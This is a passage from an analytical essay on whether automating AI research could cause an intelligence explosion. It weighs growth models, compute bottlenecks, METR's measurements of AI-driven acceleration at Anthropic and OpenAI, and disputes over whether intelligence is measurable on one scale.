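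Forethought's spreadsheet model gives a much longer delay. It starts with a 100-day training run and software that already improves about ten times as fast as today. In one case, the model reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. Starting with a 30-day training run shortens the time with retraining to 10 months.

The two calculations differ because the simpler one assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. The spreadsheet assumes that a company's runs still take three months when full automation arrives. Retraining therefore matters most if automation arrives suddenly, which is also when people would most need the extra time. It matters less if developers find many improvements that don't require a new training run, such as ways to run a model with less compute.

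Forethought showed that training time can fall as software improves, but a mathematical singularity would require it to fall towards zero. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated that software has room for about a trillionfold improvement, or 40 doublings. If developers halve the training time once every six doublings, they will halve it fewer than seven times before reaching that limit. A 100-day training run would then still take about a day. Faster chips could shorten it further, but chips also have limits.

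The calculation suggests that the need for retraining is a strong objection to a literal mathematical singularity but does little to rule out acceleration. A new generation every day would still be extraordinarily fast, and the calculation does not show that this pace would be safe.

### From human speed to machine speed

Sandberg thinks some economists are wrong to reject growth models that predict infinite knowledge. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists still use them wherever they work. A growth model can likewise describe many years of progress accurately before it fails.

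Ord thinks a limit on generation time may well be the first thing to make such a model fail. If each generation improves AI by the same percentage, he expects growth to go through four phases.

At first, people do nearly all the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once AI does everything and the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and progress levels off.

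Suppose that every generation of AI is 1.5 times as capable as the last and initially takes 12 months. AI then starts to help, and each generation takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. If this continued for ever, infinitely many generations would fit into five years, because

12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 60 months.

But if no generation can take less than a month, generations stop getting shorter after a little more than four and a half years. At five years, when capability in the model without this limit becomes infinite, AI is about 650 times as capable as at the start. It then improves about 130-fold every year until it nears a ceiling.

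If each generation added a fixed amount of ability instead of a fixed percentage, growth at machine speed would follow a straight line. The third phase would then be much less dramatic, though progress could still be far faster than people are used to.

The ceiling could lie at very different levels. AI might reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data long before it reached the limits of intelligence itself. Ord warns that people often describe an intelligence explosion as though it would produce something nearly all-knowing, when it might stop much earlier. Burtsev adds that a self-amplifying period can end when the problems within one approach become too hard, and that a new scientific advance might start another such period.

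The whole path from human speed to the ceiling is a kind of S-curve, as Modis would expect. But the mathematics doesn't support his fourteenfold limit, because an S-curve can include a very large explosion before it levels off.

In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one credible. He thinks writing code may not be what holds research back, and that current systems haven't shown that they can choose the right problems or invent new architectures. Even if AI could completely replace human researchers, growing complexity might make its progress level off.

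### What measuring r can and can't establish

In the second phase of the example, each generation raises ability by 50 per cent and the yearly percentage rate of progress by about 25 per cent, which corresponds to an r of about 1.55. An economist who measured this correctly and extended the curve would predict a mathematical singularity at five years. That forecast would be wrong, because the generation time is about to stop falling.

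While people do all the research, r is 1 − β, which is below 1. A careful study of that period could find strongly diminishing returns and just as easily make the opposite mistake, concluding that no explosion was possible. If AI later took over the research, r would rise by λ, and the same difficulty in finding ideas might no longer be enough to slow progress.

Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range of ability can show whether AI would reach infinite ability in a finite time. As long as progress doesn't stop, AI crosses any finite range in a finite time, so whether the total time is finite depends on what happens at levels nobody has yet observed. Even growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months wouldn't prove that a mathematical singularity was coming. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would be super-exponential but would never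 reach infinity.

World population shows how a well-supported curve can fail in this way. The extrapolation that predicted an infinite population by 2026 assumed, in effect, that r was 2, so that doubling the population quadrupled its growth. Sandberg describes several studies that found a good fit with such a curve, and an economic explanation for it, in which more people produce more inventions, which support more people. The population stopped following the curve after about 1970.

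It is especially difficult to measure r near the threshold of 1. If r is 1.02, AI has to improve a thousandfold for its percentage growth rate to rise by 15 per cent. If r is 0.98, the growth rate falls by 13 per cent over the same range. Estimates of AI progress are far too noisy to detect such small changes reliably, yet the simple equation reaches infinity in finite time only if r is above 1.

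Rapid progress also does not show that r is above 1. Burtsev points out that generous spending can produce fast growth without self-amplification, while a process that has just become self-amplifying may look ordinary for some time. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how much each generation of AI helps with the next and how much harder the remaining problems have become.

A measured r above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is evidence against it. Cunningham and colleagues expect r to change as people, data or compute become scarce, but they consider even a temporary period of self-sustaining acceleration important. Ord recommends also asking whether r is rising or falling, and how much further the generation time could be cut.

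## How strong the feedback is

Once AI does the research, progress keeps accelerating only if each gain in ability leads to more than one further gain of the same size. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the software loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort improves the AI.

The strength of the loop is the product of the three. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the labour it can supply. Chips for experiments stay scarce, so twice the labour raises research effort by only 41 per cent, which is half a doubling. If each full doubling of effort eventually yields 1.4 doublings of efficiency, the original doubling leads to

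1 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7

of another, and progress slows down. If extra labour could fully make up for the missing chips, the product would be 1.4, and progress would speed up. Both sides of the debate can therefore agree about how hard ideas are to find and still disagree about an explosion.

### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence on the last step comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending and wages. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but by the end this took 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity also fell in farming and medicine,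 and in the US economy as a whole it halved about every 13 years.

An intelligence explosion doesn't require constant research productivity, though Thorstad uses this kind of decline as an argument against one. Over those roughly four decades, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of the result. If chips had done the research themselves, those returns would have been far above the break-even point of one. For the whole economy, the same study implies only about a third of a doubling for each doubling of effort, far below break-even. Whether AI software could drive an explosion depends on which of these cases it resembles.

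Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took up that question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They relied mainly on studies that compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast the research effort grew. If efficiency doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, for example, each doubling of effort would have brought two doublings of efficiency. Their lowest estimate, for chess programs, was about 0.8 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, but they concluded that feedback could well outweigh diminishing returns.

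The chess figure still deserves some weight because developers of the chess engine Stockfish record the changes they test, whereas estimates for other fields often depend on rough counts of researchers. But chess engines had decades of refinement behind them, and AI research may have more easy gains left.

Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated the size of a possible explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They ran a simulation many times, drawing three uncertain numbers from wide ranges. The first is how much full automation initially speeds up software progress, from 2 to 32 times. The second is how many times efficiency doubles with each doubling of effort, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2; this number falls as software approaches its limits. The third is the total improvement possible before software reaches those limits, from 10⁶-fold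 to 10¹⁶-fold. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 per cent.

These probabilities describe the authors' uncertainty more than AI research itself. The range for returns runs from a feedback loop that fades quickly to one much stronger than break-even, and the simulation can't narrow that range. The simulation does show that a large burst of progress is possible even if returns are below one, because the initial speed-up from automation may be large enough by itself.

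A newer analysis of spending is less favourable to an explosion. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, found in November 2026 that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more research money than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is a reason for caution but doesn't rule out an explosion, since almost every model of one already assumes it. The outcome depends on whether AI cuts the cost of research faster than the problems get harder.

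### When chips are scarce

A company that copies an AI researcher thousands of times still has the same number of chips for testing the researchers' ideas. If every idea needs a large experiment, most of the new researchers will be waiting for chips.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. Suppose research labour becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to compute. If companies respond by using about 5 per cent more labour for each chip, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20 per cent more, it is 2. An elasticity of zero means that labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

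A standard formula for research effort is

(½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity,

where L is labour and C is compute. The table starts with both at 1 and keeps compute fixed.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Highest possible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

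If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. The ceiling may not be apparent while effort is far below it. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, tripling the labour raises effort by half, but all further increases in labour together can add only another third.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they looked at how the companies changed their mix of compute and staff as relative prices changed. In their baseline version the elasticity was about 2.6, which means that labour can replace compute rather well. In their other version they assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the leading models of the day. If a company has a hundred times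 as much compute as before, but a leading model also takes a hundred times as much, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. On that assumption the elasticity was roughly zero.

So changing a single assumption about what counts as an experiment changes the result from almost no bottleneck to a complete one. The data cover only four companies over eleven years, when nobody had cheap AI labour to substitute for anything. I think the study states the disagreement clearly but doesn't provide much evidence for either side.

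People who doubt the bottleneck reply that better researchers waste less compute because they choose more promising experiments, run them on a smaller scale and stop failures early. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of ability. These replies are weaker for algorithms whose advantages appear only in very large training runs. Davidson thinks that if many important advances are of this kind, software progress might be much slower without growing compute.

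OpenAI's records suggest that its own chips are in heavy demand. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models. The computing power those models received for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. A company with chips to spare would have had less reason to fill the gap so quickly. However, the figures don't show how valuable the substitute experiments were, and a shortage of chips slows research much less if the experiments waiting for them are mediocre.

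### How much faster researchers work

The remaining step, from better AI to more research labour, should be the easiest to measure, because researchers can compare people who use AI with people who don't. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial of this kind in early 2025. Experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers believed that AI was making them faster.

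A larger follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or prohibit AI use. METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the original trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4 per cent less. Both margins of error include zero effect.

METR considers these results very weak evidence of the true speed-up. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore left out many of the people and tasks with the most to gain, and METR thinks it probably understated the benefit. Participants who ran several agents at once also had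 trouble estimating how long each task had taken.

Output is easier to count than time saved. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) worked out what the figure would imply for research as a whole. If people had spent half their time coding and coding output then rose eightfold, the formula for an elasticity of 1 gives

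8^0.5 = 2.83,

so a researcher would get nearly three times as much done. The other formulas in the note also gave more than 2, and none of them counted any help with work other than coding.

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before. If each new line were worth half an old one, the result would drop to exactly 2. That large a difference in value is plausible. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed an automatic test.

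OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, they had worked less in total than the people. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

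Between January and July, the agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths, counting only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could determine. But in November, Smith cited OpenAI data showing that AI had not fully automated even the smaller research tasks.

Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the benefit of using it. Suppose that a task takes a researcher three hours, that checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and that the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch. If the agent succeeds 25 per cent of the time, delegating the task reduces the average time to 2.75 hours, a speed-up of 9 per cent. At 50 per cent the average is two hours, and the speed-up is 50 per cent. At 80 per cent the researcher works more than two and a half times as fast. Agents can therefore improve for a long time with little effect on the researcher's speed before further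 improvement has a large effect. Because the researcher still has to check every attempt, even an agent that never failed would make the researcher only six times as fast.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and presumably keep back the ones that agents would handle badly, so the success rate on those tasks doesn't measure the share of all research that AI can do. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents rose from a modest level at the start of 2026 to more than $600 a day at list prices by mid-August, but we can't infer from this how much faster the research went.

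### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Speeding up individual tasks might still do little to improve the models a company produces, so METR looked for faster improvement in the models themselves. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

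The measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale:

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Margin of error of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

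Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

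Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The benchmark trend is public, but most of the case for the 80 per cent figure is not. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it has been willing to disagree with the company. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

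The result surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also made it harder to argue, as one could from released models alone, that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

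If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Better software and more training compute both make models more capable, but training compute has not been growing any faster, so the extra progress has to come from software. If software normally accounts for half of all progress, it has to advance three times as fast to double the total, and if it normally accounts for two-thirds, two and a half times as fast. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute grows as it did before, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for that speed-up, which gives 4 to 9 times the labour.

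Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to add more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses the current figure is about ten times, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker support than it looks. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited research on how badly people judge such things. The measured output of code suggests a smaller effect. If METR's July figure of 2.83 is combined with Cotra's other assumptions, software advances about 1.7 times as fast and total progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, close to the 1.4 in the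 last row of the table. The true effect may well be larger, because the July figure covers only coding and models have improved since the spring. But an acceleration of around 1.4 times fits the public evidence at least as well as a doubling.

There is also a dispute about what caused the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute, but a company uses chips for experiments too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for testing their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

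software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour and compute both double, software progress doubles, and labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the increase. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent leaves AI with about 44 per cent. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half. The argument infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, not from data. It is still a serious objection, because OpenAI says its available compute has grown significantly since 2025, and there is little reason to think Anthropic was different.

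The division matters for an intelligence explosion because an AI can copy itself to provide more labour, but it can't provide more chips without the slower loops in chipmaking and industry. If nearly half of the acceleration came from added compute, a loop running on software alone would be correspondingly weaker.

Another possible explanation is that AI research became easier for a while. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures of AI ability. A separate trend for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models, fit the data best. People developed the reasoning technique, and it would have sped up progress even if AI had written no code. The technique can't easily explain all of METR's result, because the first reasoning models appeared during the earlier period that METR used for comparison. METR thinks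 that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that the benchmarks measure the right ability. Developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, and most benchmark tasks are of this kind. Salvaggio describes a study that gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers and asked the human researchers to grade the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but did poorly at choosing hypotheses, responding to feedback and recognising when to abandon an approach. This fits OpenAI's finding that its agents do almost no high-level planning. These results suggest that AI is mostly adding engineering labour, and that its effect will shrink unless agents also learn the other kinds of research work.

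### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Six weeks before METR's assessment, the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the present feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology, but not to explode into superintelligence soon.

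The case depends on several assumptions:

- Current data are a fair guide to how strong the loop will be.
- AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, as OpenAI's figures suggested.
- Returns diminish, so each increase in AI ability speeds up research by less than the one before.
- Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more money and compute, and perhaps better AI as well.
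- Progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration.

METR's results count most directly against the last of these, although a doubled pace is far from a runaway. The second may not hold for long, since OpenAI's agents became more successful at tasks of several lengths between January and July. The points about diminishing returns and rising costs have held up better, and Garicano and Imas later reached similar conclusions.

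The first assumption is the most questionable. Naam asks whether even fully automated research would explode, but the available data come from laboratories where people still do much of the work. Automation itself raises the exponent r, as the growth equations show, so a feedback loop that is weak while people choose the experiments could become much stronger when they no longer need to. But it could stay weak if the last tasks to be automated are the ones that matter most.

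Yudkowsky's reactor analogy allows a rough comparison with METR's figures. In the analogy, a chain reaction grows only if a number, k, exceeds 1. A loop five to ten times too weak to reach that threshold has a k of 0.1 to 0.2. Each gain from outside the loop then produces further gains of k times its size, k² times its size, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − k) times the original. That would make progress 11 to 25 per cent faster than without feedback.

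METR's main estimate is higher. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.18 times as fast as before. AI therefore sped it up by a factor of 1.6, which corresponds to a k of about 0.4. If AI caused only half the increase, k is about 0.24. Tadepalli attributes less than half to AI, which would make k lower still, close to the top of Naam's range. These figures are crude because the later rounds of feedback have had little time to take effect, and k should change as AI takes over more of the work. But they suggest that Naam and METR disagree less than their conclusions imply, and that much of the remaining disagreement is about how much of the speedup to attribute to AI and how much to chips.

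Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who interviewed Christiano, expects k to rise quickly. In an argument that Smith quotes, Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Both fields reward persistence and wide reading, and both let developers check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. Patel adds that today's models already work about ten times as fast as people. The comparison works well for improving a training program, where a test gives the answer within hours, but less well for deciding which line of research deserves a month of a company's compute, because each such decision is expensive to check and a developer can't run it thousands of times for practice. In a follow-up to the September article, Naam also argued that large groups of agents are less effective than many people believe.

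Davidson thinks METR's evidence strongly suggests that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raises the chance of an explosion after that point. A pace that has already doubled, with no matching change in the growth of compute, is hard to reconcile with the strictest bottleneck theories. It provides little evidence about a bottleneck that appears later, and if Tadepalli is right about research compute, it provides less evidence against the strict theories too. Davidson thinks the feedback loop could still be above or below break-even. Even if it is too weak to sustain acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doesn't think the world is ready for that either.

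## Whether intelligence is one scale with a human level on it

METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The single-sequence model similarly treats intelligence as one scale with people somewhere on it, since otherwise machines could not reach the human level and then pass it. Critics doubt that such a scale exists. Even if it does, the shape of the growth curve depends heavily on the units.

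### One ladder or many

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to the common picture of intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal near the bottom, a genius much higher, and AI eventually higher still. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel is far better than any person at remembering where it hid thousands of acorns, but worse at most other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expects AI to exceed people in many kinds of thinking, but he doesn't expect any single system to do everything better, because improving one ability means giving up some of another.

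Kelly is right about the animals, but his conclusion goes too far. Suppose thinking had only two dimensions, mathematics and judgement, and people scored 100 on both. An AI that scored 150 in mathematics and 60 in judgement would average 105, but if judgement counted three times as much as mathematics, it would average 82.5. Whether this AI has passed people depends on the weights, and we can't work out the right weights by examining the AI. An AI that scored 150 in mathematics and 110 in judgement would be ahead on any weighting. To rule that out, Kelly needs his claim about trade-offs between abilities. That claim has not held up well, since general language models have improved at translation, programming and mathematics together. Kelly's own list of possible minds also includes one "capable of creating a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind".

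In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. As Ord explains it, this means measuring ability relative to the data, computation and built-in knowledge that produced it. If training takes about 100,000 times as much computation as human learning, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assumed, an AI could do a leading researcher's job and still be a very inefficient learner. Chollet could reasonably deny that it had human-level intelligence, but it would still speed up AI research. Its inefficiency would matter most when the research required a skill with few examples to learn from.

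One reply to Kelly is that abilities tend to be correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, which is why IQ is a useful summary. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI models show the same pattern across benchmarks. This is good evidence that we can rank models, but not that we can measure the distances between them. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 on its index and now scores it at 150, because Epoch changed the scale.

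Another reply is to combine all the dimensions into one scale. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its average performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. Every agent gets a score between 0 and 1, but the score still depends on the choice of weights.

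The best reply to Kelly is Chalmers's point that one self-amplifying capacity can be enough for an intelligence explosion. In recent models, that capacity is skill at AI research. The argument then doesn't require a single scale of intelligence that ranks a dolphin against a gorilla. However, research requires several skills, including programming, choosing questions and judging evidence, so a smaller version of Kelly's problem remains.

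### Chess ratings and the shape of the curve

Chess has an unusually clear measure of skill, the Elo rating, but people still disagree about how fast computers improved at it. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to take 64 per cent of the points in their games. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (CITP Blog, 2018) that chess programs had historically gained about 50 points a year. He showed in an earlier post that their ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. Neil Thompson of MIT has made a similar claim about chess and about practical fields such as weather forecasting.

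Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential growth in intelligence brought only steady gains in design ability. If intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to log I, then it grows roughly like t × log t, which is barely faster than a straight line, and Good's explosion would not happen.

Ord answers that the straight line comes from the choice of units. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. Each 400-point gain multiplies those odds by ten. The table shows a program that gains 50 points a year against a human who never improves.

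| Year | Rating compared with the opponent | Points won for each point lost | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 16 | Equal | 1 | 50% |
| 24 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 32 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the ratings form a straight line, the odds form an exponential and the share of points forms an S-curve.

Felten had already heard this objection from readers and accepted that anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential by rescaling it. He defended Elo as the natural scale, partly because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. Those classes reflect how people sort players, but they don't measure how much better one class is than the next. His position is stronger in fields with more obvious units, such as image recognition, where researchers can measure the share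 of pictures a system gets wrong.

Felten's argument also has a gap unrelated to units. The chess graph relates computing power to playing strength, whereas his equation relates a machine's intelligence to its ability to design other machines. The programs on the graph did not design their successors, so they provide little evidence about that second relationship. Felten presented the equation only as a plausible possibility, and the chess results support about that much.

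The choice of units also affects the growth equations. If A grows exponentially, the exponent r is 1, but if we record the same progress as log A, it becomes a straight line and r is 0. Ord shows that a mathematical singularity remains after this change, because when A becomes infinite at some date, so does log A. Growth that is super-exponential in A may not be super-exponential in log A. Economists avoid much of the difficulty by measuring the efficiency of software, since halving the compute needed for a given result has a clear meaning, but this measures the compute needed for intelligence more than its level.

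### Infinite on one scale, 100 per cent on another

A quantity that becomes infinite on one scale can stay finite on another. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. Suppose an AI does one-hour tasks and fails at 10 per cent of them, or once every ten hours on average. If its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month, the mean time between failures is 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine and infinite after ten. Over the same ten months, its success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent. The mean time between failures would have reached a mathematical singularity, but in practice the AI would only have stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

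Hutter had described a similar case in chess. If perfect play counts as 1 and a program's skill I steadily approaches it, 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity, although the last improvements hardly change how the program plays. He cautions, however, that a tiny advantage might still decide who wins among nearly perfect rivals.

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, behaves similarly in some ways. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI should complete half the time. METR has experts and AI systems attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to how an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where it crosses 50 per cent.

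A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. The AI usually finishes two-hour tasks much faster than a person would. It also does not have an even chance of success at every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

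The horizon resembles a time between failures. If an AI has a 10 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake for each hour a task would take a human, it will finish a task of about 6.6 hours half the time. If the chance falls to 1 per cent, the horizon rises to 69 hours, and if it falls to zero, the horizon is infinite. An AI with an infinite horizon would have mastered one kind of task at any length, but Ord points out that it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

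In a note for METR (January 2026), a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper accepts that AGI might well have an infinite horizon, so that growth in the horizon would eventually become super-exponential. Forecasts are very sensitive to how this happens. In the AI Futures timelines model, changing that assumption alone can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A horizon that curves upwards is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, because growing reliability could produce the same curve.

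Lewis gives another reason not to treat hours as units of ability. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve. If hours measured ability directly, one update would have added more ability than all previous work on AI. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with the difficulty of a task, so a steady gain in ability looks like an exponential gain in hours. If so, the shape of the curve depends as much on how long people take to do harder tasks as on how quickly AI improves.

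### Thinking faster and thinking better

A measure of how quickly or cheaply AI works can also grow explosively while the quality of its thinking stays the same. Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow very rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level.

He imagines people living as software in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the people and their world equally, the inhabitants notice only that events outside seem to slow down. Observers outside see them live faster, but nobody in the simulation makes better decisions than before. If the computers' owners use the extra computing power to add inhabitants instead, individuals become no more intelligent, although the society might.

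If only the thinker speeds up, it has more time to think between events and should decide better, up to the limit of what its information allows. For example, an AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast while its experiments take as long as ever could plan each experiment more carefully, but it would have no more results to learn from.

Yudkowsky's doublings, Solomonoff's growing research community and the models of software efficiency require only faster or cheaper thinking, not better minds. They could still compress decades of research into a few years, so Hutter's distinction matters more for which problems an explosion could solve than for how disruptive it would be. The boundary isn't sharp, as Hutter accepts, because many algorithms give better answers with more computing time.

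### The human level in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems, such as the Navier–Stokes problem, while OpenAI's agents still failed at many routine research tasks. In June, METR (2026) found similarly uneven results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model could complete some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

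*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon had reached about one working week. But METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

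*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee. A general factor can evidently rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to whether they can do a particular job.

AI systems' abilities vary widely between fields. According to METR's January note, time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee is about two minutes. No single date could mark when a system with such uneven abilities reached the human level.

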